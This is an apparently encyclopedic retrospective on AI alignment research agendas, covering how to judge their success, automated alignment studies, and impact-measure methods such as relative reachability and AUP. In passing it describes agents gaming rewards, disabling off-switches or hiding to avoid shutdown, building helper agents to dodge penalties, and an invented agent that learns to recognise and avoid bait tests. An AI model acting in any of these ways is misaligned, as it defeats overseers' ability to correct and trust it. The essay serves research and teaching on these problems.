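# Which AI alignment research agendas delivered results: a retrospective

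## What an alignment research agenda is

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when those people cannot check its work. It is one part of AI safety. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Since about 2015, researchers have backed a series of approaches to alignment, several of which drew much attention and then lost it. There is no agreed account of what those approaches delivered.

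*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) reports that two researchers, Grietzer and Jha, want to drop the word "alignment" because it covers six different problems, ranging from takeover by AI agents to the long-term effects of AI on society. The narrower sense, which concerns intentions, is the useful one for a history of methods. In this sense, a chatbot is misaligned if it flatters its user because its training rewarded flattery, but not if it gives a wrong answer because it lacks the facts.

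### Agendas and theories of change

An alignment research agenda is a sustained line of research with a stated method and explanation of how success would make AI safer. It can span dozens of papers by people who never work together. Arb Research, which sorted the field into about 70 agendas in 2025, acknowledges that the boundaries are messy and that an agenda may be united by similar methods, similar aims, or simply "something sociological about leaders and collaborators".

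Agendas also differ in how much anyone directs them. Arb Research puts Anthropic's "circuits" work at the directed end, with a team that has a clear programme and tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. "Iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs, is at the undirected end. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff do this work, most of them at AI companies, and nobody leads them. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers labelled iterative alignment a "non-agenda" and wrote its rationale themselves, marking it as imputed.

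The same reviewers call an agenda "an odd unit", since it leaves out exploratory work that has no manifesto. Any history organised by agendas has the same bias. Readers can tell whether researchers achieved what they hoped to only if the researchers wrote those goals down.

Researchers usually write down an agenda as a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to lead to safer AI. Arb Research gives one for methods that try to extract hidden knowledge from a model. A powerful model may hold information that it leaves out of its answers, such as the fact that it is being tested. If researchers could read that information from the model's internals, they could supervise the model reliably even when its answers were deceptive.

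For an interpretability agenda to work, the relevant information must exist inside the model in a form that people can read. The method must find that information rather than something correlated with it. The method must also keep working in more capable models, and developers must act on what they read. A single paper tends to test one of these conditions, so a good paper can belong to an agenda that never meets them all. How many conditions an agenda must meet to count as a success is a separate question.

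### Agents, models and measurements

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to earn more reward over time. Later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones.

What the system learns depends on the reward, which stands in for what the designer wants. Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot one point for each piece of dirt it picks up. A robot that empties its bag onto the floor and starts again will outscore one that cleans the room and stops. The training has worked correctly, but the reward doesn't match what the designer wanted. Much early alignment work dealt with this kind of mismatch.

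A language model is a large neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes a paragraph by picking one of the likely continuations, adding it to the text and predicting again. This first stage of training does not make the model helpful. It may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on a smaller and more selective set of examples or with a reward, to change how it behaves.

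Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. In a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for each fragment of text and passes it to the next layer. Activations change with every input, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Arb Research's main division of present-day work is roughly between "white-box" methods, which use the model's internals, and "black-box" methods, which use only its inputs and outputs.

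A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher collects the activations that a model computes on requests which people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and fits one coefficient to each position in the list. For a new request with activations a₁ to aₙ, the probe computes

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

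and flags the request if the result is above zero. The coefficients w₁ to wₙ pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the sum measures how far a given input lies along it. (When researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "refusal direction" in a model, this is the picture they have in mind.) A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations and easy to read off. It does not show that the model makes any use of it.

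Probes take little compute to fit and run, so they often serve as a baseline, the simplest existing method that a new method must beat to justify its complexity. Suppose an elaborate tool catches 18 of 20 harmful requests and a probe catches 19. Researchers may still learn something about the model from the tool, but a company that wants to block harmful requests has no reason to choose it over the probe. "Baseline" has a different meaning in work on impact measures, which are penalties that discourage an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. There it means the state against which researchers measure the change.

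Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley, gives it a separate heading, for cases where direct evaluation is impossible or impractical. A reader can check a summary of a two-page letter against the letter, but cannot check a summary of ten thousand documents or find a subtle flaw in a long computer program that a system wrote in a minute. Training that relies on human judgement has a problem in such cases, because people will reward whatever looks right to them.

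### From simulated worlds to language models

Until about 2019, most alignment experiments used reinforcement learning agents in small simulated worlds, such as a video game, a robot simulation, or a grid of squares with a few objects in it. These worlds suited theory because the researcher wrote the reward and so knew exactly where it departed from the intention. A grid world also had few enough states to compute which ones an agent could still reach from its current one. The agent also started with no knowledge, so its behaviour was fairly easy to trace back to its training.

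Large language models changed all of these conditions. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had a system that could attempt a wide range of tasks from a few examples or an instruction in ordinary language. Such a model has already learned a good deal about people and their purposes before anyone trains it with a reward. Nobody can list the states of the world that its answers might affect, so methods that need such a list are hard to apply.

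The change helped other ideas. Debate is a scalable oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. When researchers proposed it in 2018, no AI system could sustain an argument in prose, so early tests used substitutes. The change also gave methods that search activations for meaning far more to study, since a model that can write about medicine or law must represent something about them.

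The two periods overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs, began with games and simulated robots and then moved to language models. The yearly reviews now list it under iterative alignment. Reinforcement learning has also come back. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* observed that language model training had previously involved little of it, and that "reasoning" models, which depend on it heavily, had arrived only that September. The review warned that any safety properties people saw in language models might not survive such changes.

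### The agendas in order of time

| Agenda | Start | Peak | Turning point | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures | about 2015 | 2018–2020 | 2020–2022: experiments move from simulated worlds to language models | An agent that avoids needless side effects, without a full list of what people value |
| Learning from human feedback (RLHF) | 2017 | 2022–2023 | 2022: companies use it to train public chat assistants | People can convey a goal by comparing outputs, without having to write the goal down |
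| Debate, before capable language models | 2018 | 2018–2020 | 2020: researchers describe obfuscated arguments, long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate | A person can judge answers beyond their own ability by hearing both sides |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | 2022 | 2023 | late 2023: researchers at Google DeepMind publish a critique | A truth direction in a model's activations, found without labels from pairs of opposite statements |
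| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2025: Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the work lower priority | Activations rewritten as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, each with a meaning people can read |
| Debate between language models | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2025: researchers propose prover-estimator debate, a new protocol | The promise of 2018, with real AI debaters to test it on |
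| Programmes with a postmortem | varies | varies | 2018–2025: the researchers publish their own account of why the work fell short | varies |

The start dates are the most certain, since each is based on a first proposal or a first set of results. The peak dates are judgements about when the work that others built on or disputed came out, and another historian might put some of them a year earlier or later.

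A turning point is an event after which an agenda changed direction, scale or audience. It need not be a setback; for RLHF, it was adoption by industry. Work on an agenda can also continue after its turning point. For example, Arb Research lists the DeepMind team's announcement about sparse autoencoders among the outputs of the year to November 2025, and its reviewers counted 44 outputs that year under sparse coding, the heading that covers sparse autoencoders.

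### Missing records

Alignment researchers kept no common record of their field's past. The first yearly review, published in 2023 to index every live agenda, opened by complaining that researchers had almost no shared knowledge of what everyone was doing, which projects people had abandoned and why, or which had only changed names. Its lead compiler added that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

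In later editions, the reviewers have tried to fill part of the gap with a list headed "Graveyard". The 2024 list includes the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research institute that closed that year; the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a mathematical programme on idealised agents; and many people who had left OpenAI. The list mixes institutions, research programmes and career moves, and gives no reason for any entry. The reviewers add that some of the people concerned still work on alignment elsewhere. MIRI had become a policy organisation by 2024.

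Agendas can be hard to track by name. OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment in 2023 to align an AI system that could itself do alignment research. The 2024 Graveyard lists the team, and a year later Arb Research could find no named successor. People outside OpenAI can't easily tell how much of the work ended and how much continued under other names. The reviewers use only public information, so an agenda that has gone quiet may have ended or may be continuing inside a company that has stopped publishing. For most of the agendas with no public output in 2025, they wrote to the people involved to ask whether the work was continuing.

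The promises also change. The reviewers grade each agenda by how difficult a version of the alignment problem it targets. In the easiest grade, a model's written reasoning reflects its real computation, and deception is hard for models to learn. In the hardest, models seek power and hide what they are doing from the start. A "pessimistic" grade lies between. In 2024 the reviewers placed sparse coding in the pessimistic grade. In 2025 they moved it to the easiest, by then labelled "average", although the theory of change they listed for it had hardly altered. These grades are the reviewers' guesses and may be poor evidence of what the researchers themselves believed. Still, the same experimental result could count as a failure by the 2024 grade and a fair success by the 2025 one.

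Outside criticism fills only some of the gaps. Arb Research found technical critiques of agendas "somewhat rare", but said that its search, which took about two hours per entry, had probably missed many. If an agenda has neither a postmortem from its researchers nor a critique from anyone else, later readers can see only that the papers stopped.

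## Standards for saying that an agenda delivered

Two people can agree about every experiment an agenda produced and still disagree about whether it delivered. One may judge it by what the researchers promised, and the other by what AI companies now use. People apply at least six standards in such arguments, and the same work often meets some but not others.

### Promises and replications

Judging researchers by their own stated aim seems fairest, because it does not hold them to goals they never had. This requires a statement of the aim written before the results came in, so that a reader can compare the two.

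It is hard to set one standard for all agendas because their aims differ in kind. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an early draft that Nanda has since marked as extremely out of date, sorts alignment work by its motive. Some researchers start from one way that AI could cause a catastrophe and look for a way to prevent it. Others write a plan for building safe AI and test it. Others do what Nanda called de-confusion, conceptual work on what terms such as "intelligence" and "values" mean. An experiment can show that a plan fails, but it is hard to say what would count as failure for de-confusion.

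Even the plans are less definite than they sound. Nanda thought of them as "a series of confusions to explore and assumptions to test". For debate he listed two assumptions: the debaters are evenly matched, and true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. An experiment that refuted the second assumption would satisfy a researcher who set out to test it but disappoint one who set out to build a truthful system. This standard also favors modest promises. A group that promises a way to supervise superhuman systems will probably fail to deliver it, but may still do more good than a group that promises a slightly better score on one dataset and probably achieves it.

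Replication avoids some of these problems because it tests an agenda's central claim rather than its ambition. A result is replicated when a second group gets it with other models and other data. Replications of alignment research should also include larger models and realistic conditions, because an agenda's theory of change is usually about future systems.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. Those experiments used models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters.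 When the AI company Anthropic applied the best method to its production model Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to tell from noise. The company tried only one simple evaluation there, so the failure is not conclusive either.

A claim can also replicate consistently without bringing the agenda closer to its goal. Suppose one direction in the activations separates true sentences from false ones in every model tested. That direction might still be useless for detecting when a model lies to its user.

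### Baselines and adoption

A stricter standard is whether the method beats a simple baseline on a practical downstream task, such as detecting harmful requests. The two need to be compared on the same data and tuned with equal care, because otherwise the result could mostly reflect a difference in effort. Sparse autoencoders did poorly in several comparisons of this kind.

A downstream test can come too early for basic science. For example, a tool for finding out what a network has learned may be worse than a linear probe at detection and still be worth having, because the probe needs labelled examples and the tool is meant for cases in which nobody yet knows what to look for. This defence is reasonable, but it gets weaker every year unless the researchers also say what practical success would look like and roughly when they expect it.

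Adoption by developers is some evidence that an agenda delivered, since they have to pay for the methods they use, but it is not conclusive because they also have commercial reasons to adopt them. For example, an assistant that follows instructions is easier to sell, and RLHF became standard across the industry without any agreement that it made AI systems safer. The best evidence of adoption is a developer's own account of how it trained or audited a released model, especially if the method changed a decision.

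Lack of adoption is just as hard to interpret. A company may use a method without disclosing it, or reject a good method because it is expensive to run. And nobody has much reason yet to adopt a method meant for systems much more capable than today's.

### Knowledge, and Lakatos on research programmes

An agenda can fail to produce a working method and still teach the field something. Showing that it did requires later work whose design would have to change if the agenda's findings were false. Citation counts are a poor substitute, because researchers cite papers from fashionable areas in their introductions without using them.

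Reliable negative results also count as knowledge. To get one, researchers must try seriously to make the method work in several settings, and preferably find out why it failed. Later researchers can learn almost nothing from one badly tuned run that shows no effect.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a line of research over time. He described a research programme as a hard core of ideas that its members do not give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when an experiment goes wrong. He did not consider these adjustments a fault, because he thought every scientific theory faces "an ocean of counterexamples". In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos set two conditions for accepting a new theory. It must predict facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, and some of those predictions must turn out to be true. A programme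 is progressive if its revisions keep meeting these conditions, and degenerating if they only explain away results that people already have. LSE's summary of his talk on science and pseudoscience gives the return of Halley's comet and the bending of light by gravity as examples of successful prediction.

To apply this distinction to debate, suppose an experiment finds that judges do no better after hearing two AI systems argue. The researchers could reply that the judges had too little time. That reply would be progressive if they then predicted which questions judges will get right with an hour instead of ten minutes, and the prediction held. If they only explain each failure afterwards, saying that these judges were too rushed and the next ones too inexperienced, the programme is degenerating.

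The main objection is that a programme can recover. Lakatos wrote that checking whether a new prediction holds "may take an indefinite time", so nobody can show at a given date that a bad stretch is final. Debate, for example, could not be tested properly until capable language models existed. An assessor in 2021 could have described that delay accurately but wrongly concluded that it was permanent.

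The objection is right about final verdicts but matters less for decisions. Researchers' time is limited, so a funder can reasonably leave a programme that might one day recover. Lakatos also held that a theory is falsified only when there is a better one, which explains the old theory's successes and predicts more. By that standard, a poor record is a reason to leave an alignment agenda only if there is something better to work on.

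### What would have happened anyway

None of these standards shows that an agenda made a difference. If three groups were about to publish the same idea, the group that published first brought it forward by only a few months. If the researchers would otherwise have done something more useful, that work was lost, and the loss doesn't appear in any paper.

Funders presumably care most about this counterfactual standard, but it has the least evidence. Historians can look for independent discoveries made at about the same time, or ask developers what they had planned to do. Beyond that they rely mostly on judgement. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, the interviewer asked the experts to imagine that the safety community's work had prevented an existential catastrophe that AI would otherwise have caused, and to say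 what that work had been. The answers included technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. These are guesses about the future, from a sample that the interviewer did not claim was representative.

The same experts disagreed about the field's past mistakes. One of the more common complaints was that the safety community had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race between them. If that is right, some work made things worse, and judging agendas by their influence would count that work as a success.

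### An attempt to score methods by outcome

Counterfactuals are easy to observe on a small scale. An experimenter can train a model with a method and without it, then compare the two. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such comparisons for many methods. Its automated researchers were agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8.

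The ten target failures were sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The rules barred them from using benchmark data or copying behaviour from a stronger model.

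Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

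Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains persisted in Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays a difficult user over several turns and a judge model grades the worst behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The people could not see a score and revise, a serious disadvantage when one stuck benchmark reduces the total to zero. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck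 pushed it upwards. Anthropic's headline comparison for deception sets the agents' best methods, at 85% of the gap, against the average human proposal, at 20%. Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The study is more useful here as evidence that an outcome score can be accurate for one benchmark and still be a poor measure of the failure that the benchmark is meant to represent. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two related benchmarks that they had not worked on, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on one of them. Using several benchmarks helped, but in the Petri audits for deception, the winning method still did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. The check on general ability could also miss a drop of about 11 points,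 and instruction-following fell in all ten winning models.

One part of the study comes close to measuring how useful an idea from an older agenda is. For sycophancy, agents restricted to plain fine-tuning on data of their choice closed 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the last increase mainly to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. This suggests that white-box research has produced something useful in practice, though the comparison covers one failure in one small model, with a single run for each condition.

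Most of the agendas in this history would be much harder to score in this way. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks. They say that some tasks are too hard to supervise for their approach, including scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it internally represents as true). A revised version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that in the harder cases, research can look convincing but contain a serious error that neither people nor AI systems notice, so developers wrongly believe they have aligned a system.

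### A checklist

Each of the six standards can be put as a question and answered yes, partly, no or unknown as of a stated date. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because nobody knows how to weigh adoption against replication.

1. Did the researchers achieve what they had said they would?
2. Did other groups reproduce the central claim, including on larger or newer models?
3. Did the method beat a well-tuned simple baseline on a practical task?
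4. Did developers use it to train or audit real models, and was safety the reason?
5. Does later work depend on what the agenda found, including its negative results?
6. Is there evidence that the same thing would not have happened soon anyway?

In an invented agenda called bait testing, researchers leave fake passwords where an AI agent will find them, and they promise that this will expose any agent that is planning to seize control. Their central claim is that agents that misbehave elsewhere take the bait more often than other agents. Two other groups confirm this, including on larger models, so the answer to question 2 is yes. Then a more capable agent learns to recognise the bait and avoids it, so the promise fails. In a test on 50 misbehaving agents, bait catches 31, while a second model that reads the agents' logs catches 45. Three companies still adopt bait testing, but mainly because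 fake passwords also catch human intruders, so the answer to question 4 is "partly". Other researchers start to study how models recognise tests, building directly on the finding that the capable agent avoided the bait. On question 6, someone would probably have tried the method on AI agents within a year or so anyway, because security engineers were already planting fake passwords to catch people.

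## Impact measures, 2015 to 2022

Impact measures penalize an agent for making large changes to the world. Researchers developed them because they expected designers to get an agent's reward wrong somewhere, and the penalty should reduce the harm from such mistakes.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, described reward design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers write a reward, watch what the agent does, correct the reward and run the agent again. The attainable utility penalty is meant to keep the agent's mistakes correctable in later rounds. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, the designers can fix that in the next round, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the right reward comes too late.

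The essay *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists what researchers hoped such a penalty could do: restrain a system whose goal is nearly right, serve as a precaution while testing a dangerous system, confine early systems to narrow tasks, and clarify what "impact" means. A penalty used as a precaution during testing only has to be strict, but one that restrains a working assistant must also let it do its work.

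### Relative reachability

At DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what the agent makes impossible. At each time step t, their agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t. The term d is the deviation of the state that follows from a comparison state, s′. The designers choose β, which sets the price of deviation. Relative reachability defines the deviation as

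d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max( reach(s′_t; s) − reach(s_t; s), 0 )

The sum runs over every state s in S, the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. The function reach(x; y) measures the agent's ability to get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it cannot. A discounted version reduces this value slightly for each step required, so even a reversible move incurs some penalty. Taking the maximum with zero penalizes the agent for states it has put out of reach and gives it no credit for new ones it can reach.

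Earlier methods measured only whether the agent could still return to one particular state. That penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without further penalty. Averaging over all states makes the penalty grow with each vase broken.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, replaced states with goals. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with its task. The formula uses Q-values. A Q-value, as the host of the podcast AXRP (2021) explains, measures how well an agent can achieve a goal if it takes a given action in a given state. In the 2019 paper, the agent's reward becomes

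r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × [ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ] / [ Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i is the Q-value for the i-th auxiliary goal, and the sums run over all the auxiliary goals. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of those goals, and λ sets the penalty's weight, as β does above.

The argument for protecting an agent's ability to achieve arbitrary goals is that its abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase and decrease together. Spilled paint, for example, obstructs every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to write down. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary goals at random and still expected this to help protect the ability to achieve the correct one.

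Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is closely related to relative reachability. Under mild conditions, the two are equivalent if AUP uses one auxiliary goal for each state and penalizes only losses in the agent's ability to achieve those goals. AUP also penalizes gains, to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If an agent foresees that people will switch it off unless it hides, hiding increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

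### A vase on the direct path

In an invented example, a robot moves through a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the top left, A, and must reach the top right, B. A vase stands between them and breaks if the robot enters its square. The robot gains 1 point for reaching B and loses 0.1 for every move. The direct route takes two moves and scores 0.8, while the detour through the bottom row takes four and scores 0.6, so without a penalty the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

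This world has 11 states. The vase is whole in five of them, one for each square the robot can stand on without breaking it, and broken in the other six. A robot that stays at A can reach all 11. Once it enters the vase's square, it can no longer reach the five states with a whole vase, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. The robot can reach all 11 states from every state on the detour, so the deviation there is 0.

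In this example, AUP uses two auxiliary goals. The first gives 1 point for each step the vase is intact, and the second gives 1 point for each step the robot spends at B. Each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the robot stands still at A, it can score 10 on the first goal and 7.29 on the second. If it enters the vase's square, it can score 1 and 8.1. The penalty for that move is (9 + 0.81) / 17.29, or 0.57, and the second move, to B, adds 0.11. The detour also incurs a small penalty, because every move changes the robot's distance from B.

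| Route | Points before penalty | Relative reachability penalty | Total (β = 1) | AUP penalty | Total (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, breaks the vase | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Detour | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Both penalties make the robot go round the vase. With relative reachability, any β above 0.44 is enough. Krakovna and colleagues also wanted agents to break things when the task requires it, as in making an omelette. In a version that tests this, an egg replaces the vase, and the robot is rewarded only if it reaches B with the egg broken. At β = 1 the robot breaks the egg, for a net return of 0.35. Above β = 1.76 it stands still forever. Neither formula represents what the task requires, so only the size of the penalty relative to the reward separates a side effect from a necessary effect.

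### The comparison state

Both formulas measure change relative to a baseline, and several early failures came from choosing a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues built small test environments to expose these failures, and scored agents from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour.

Measuring an impact penalty from the starting state, the obvious baseline, can cause a failure called interference, in which the agent prevents changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal nearby. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0. It did so because the starting state can't be restored once someone eats the sushi.

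The inaction comparison uses the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Suppose instead that the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so an agent that saved it receives a penalty for the difference at every later step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The discounted form of relative reachability scored 0 on this task, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

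AUP introduced the stepwise inaction comparison, which measures the effect of the agent's latest action against what would have happened if it had done nothing for that step only. The agent is penalized for each change once, so it gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But the comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so the agent gets no penalty for the breakage. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can disable an off-switch during its first two steps. Disabling it at once hardly changes what the agent can attain, because it could also have waited and disabled it one step later. With the discount factor in their experiments, the penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250.

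Both groups fixed this by simulating two futures and comparing them, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it only does nothing. This requires a model that can predict the results of doing nothing, and doing nothing is not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

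### Acting through a second agent

AUP measures what one agent can attain, so an agent that can build another has a loophole. Suppose a robot could attain 10 units on its auxiliary goals by standing still, and switching on a helper would raise this to 14. AUP would penalize the robot for the difference of 4. But the robot could avoid this penalty by programming the helper to obstruct it just enough to keep the figure at 10. From the next step on, the helper runs whether or not the robot moves, so a stepwise comparison includes the helper's work on both sides, and the helper pursues the original reward without penalty.

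Relative reachability has a similar gap, because it penalizes only losses of reachability and a helper can make new states reachable. Designers could try to count the helper's abilities as the robot's own, but they would need a definition of where one agent ends and another begins. The loophole follows from the definitions. The published experiments did not test it, since their agents could move, push or remove things but could not build other agents.

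### Gridworld results

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 if it caused the side effect, though it never observed that loss. The learning version of AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and trained for 6,000 episodes. The main version planned with a perfect model of its world.

| Failure tested | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP with planning | AUP without a model |
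|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | passes |

AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability did not, but Turner and colleagues did not attribute the difference to AUP's auxiliary goals. When they changed one design choice at a time, AUP failed too. With the inaction comparison it put the vase back, and with a penalty on losses alone it disabled the off-switch. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise comparison and penalized gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues later tried all the combinations in their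 own worlds, and both measures did well with the stepwise comparison. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate world.

These experiments also made the penalty's weight easier to set than it would be in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight, β, in each world and kept the one with the best true performance. A designer who could measure true performance would have little need for an impact measure. In AUP's worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to attain anything more, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. With a task reward of 1, an agent with λ above 1 never finished.

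Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation (AUP) could scale to larger environments without changes. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues called the exact version intractable beyond gridworlds. AUP had better prospects of scaling because it needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary goal.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. They wrote that both measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) likewise noted that earlier work on side effects had mostly used simple gridworlds.

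Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds. An agent moves around a large board and earns points for creating grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed these patterns by the end of the episode. An undisturbed board scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

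Random goals over whole screens would have taken far too long to learn, so Turner and colleagues used a single goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how to increase it. For the remaining 3.9 million steps (in most tasks), the agent trained on its real task with the AUP penalty, still without being told that green cells mattered.

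The main comparison was with an agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty. A third agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state.

| Task | AUP's side effects (PPO = 100%) | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | higher | about as safe, less reward |
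| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same | much safer, less reward |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower | safer, less reward |
| Create cells while new yellow cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% | usually earned nothing |

AUP cut side effects in all four tasks and lost reward in only one, a success for a method that critics had expected to work only in toy worlds. Its advantage over the simple penalty is less clear. Where the board was otherwise static, the simple penalty matched AUP or did better on side effects, because it penalised almost exactly what the score measured. The simple penalty failed when the board changed by itself, which is the case that matters outside a game.

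There were other reasons to be cautious about these results. Turner and colleagues evaluated each agent on the boards it had trained on, usually eight, and side effects tended to rise as they added boards. Results also varied with the choice of boards. The method did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and they could not explain why. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards but was unrelated to the theory. Raising the penalty's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving.

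### The objections of 2019

A year before the SafeLife paper, Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner, wrote that he thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. Other researchers had told him the same. Turner publicly asked for their reasons and listed some that he had come up with in five minutes. Among other things, he worried that competition would push developers to drop a penalty that reduced performance, and that the first developer to set the penalty too low could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution.

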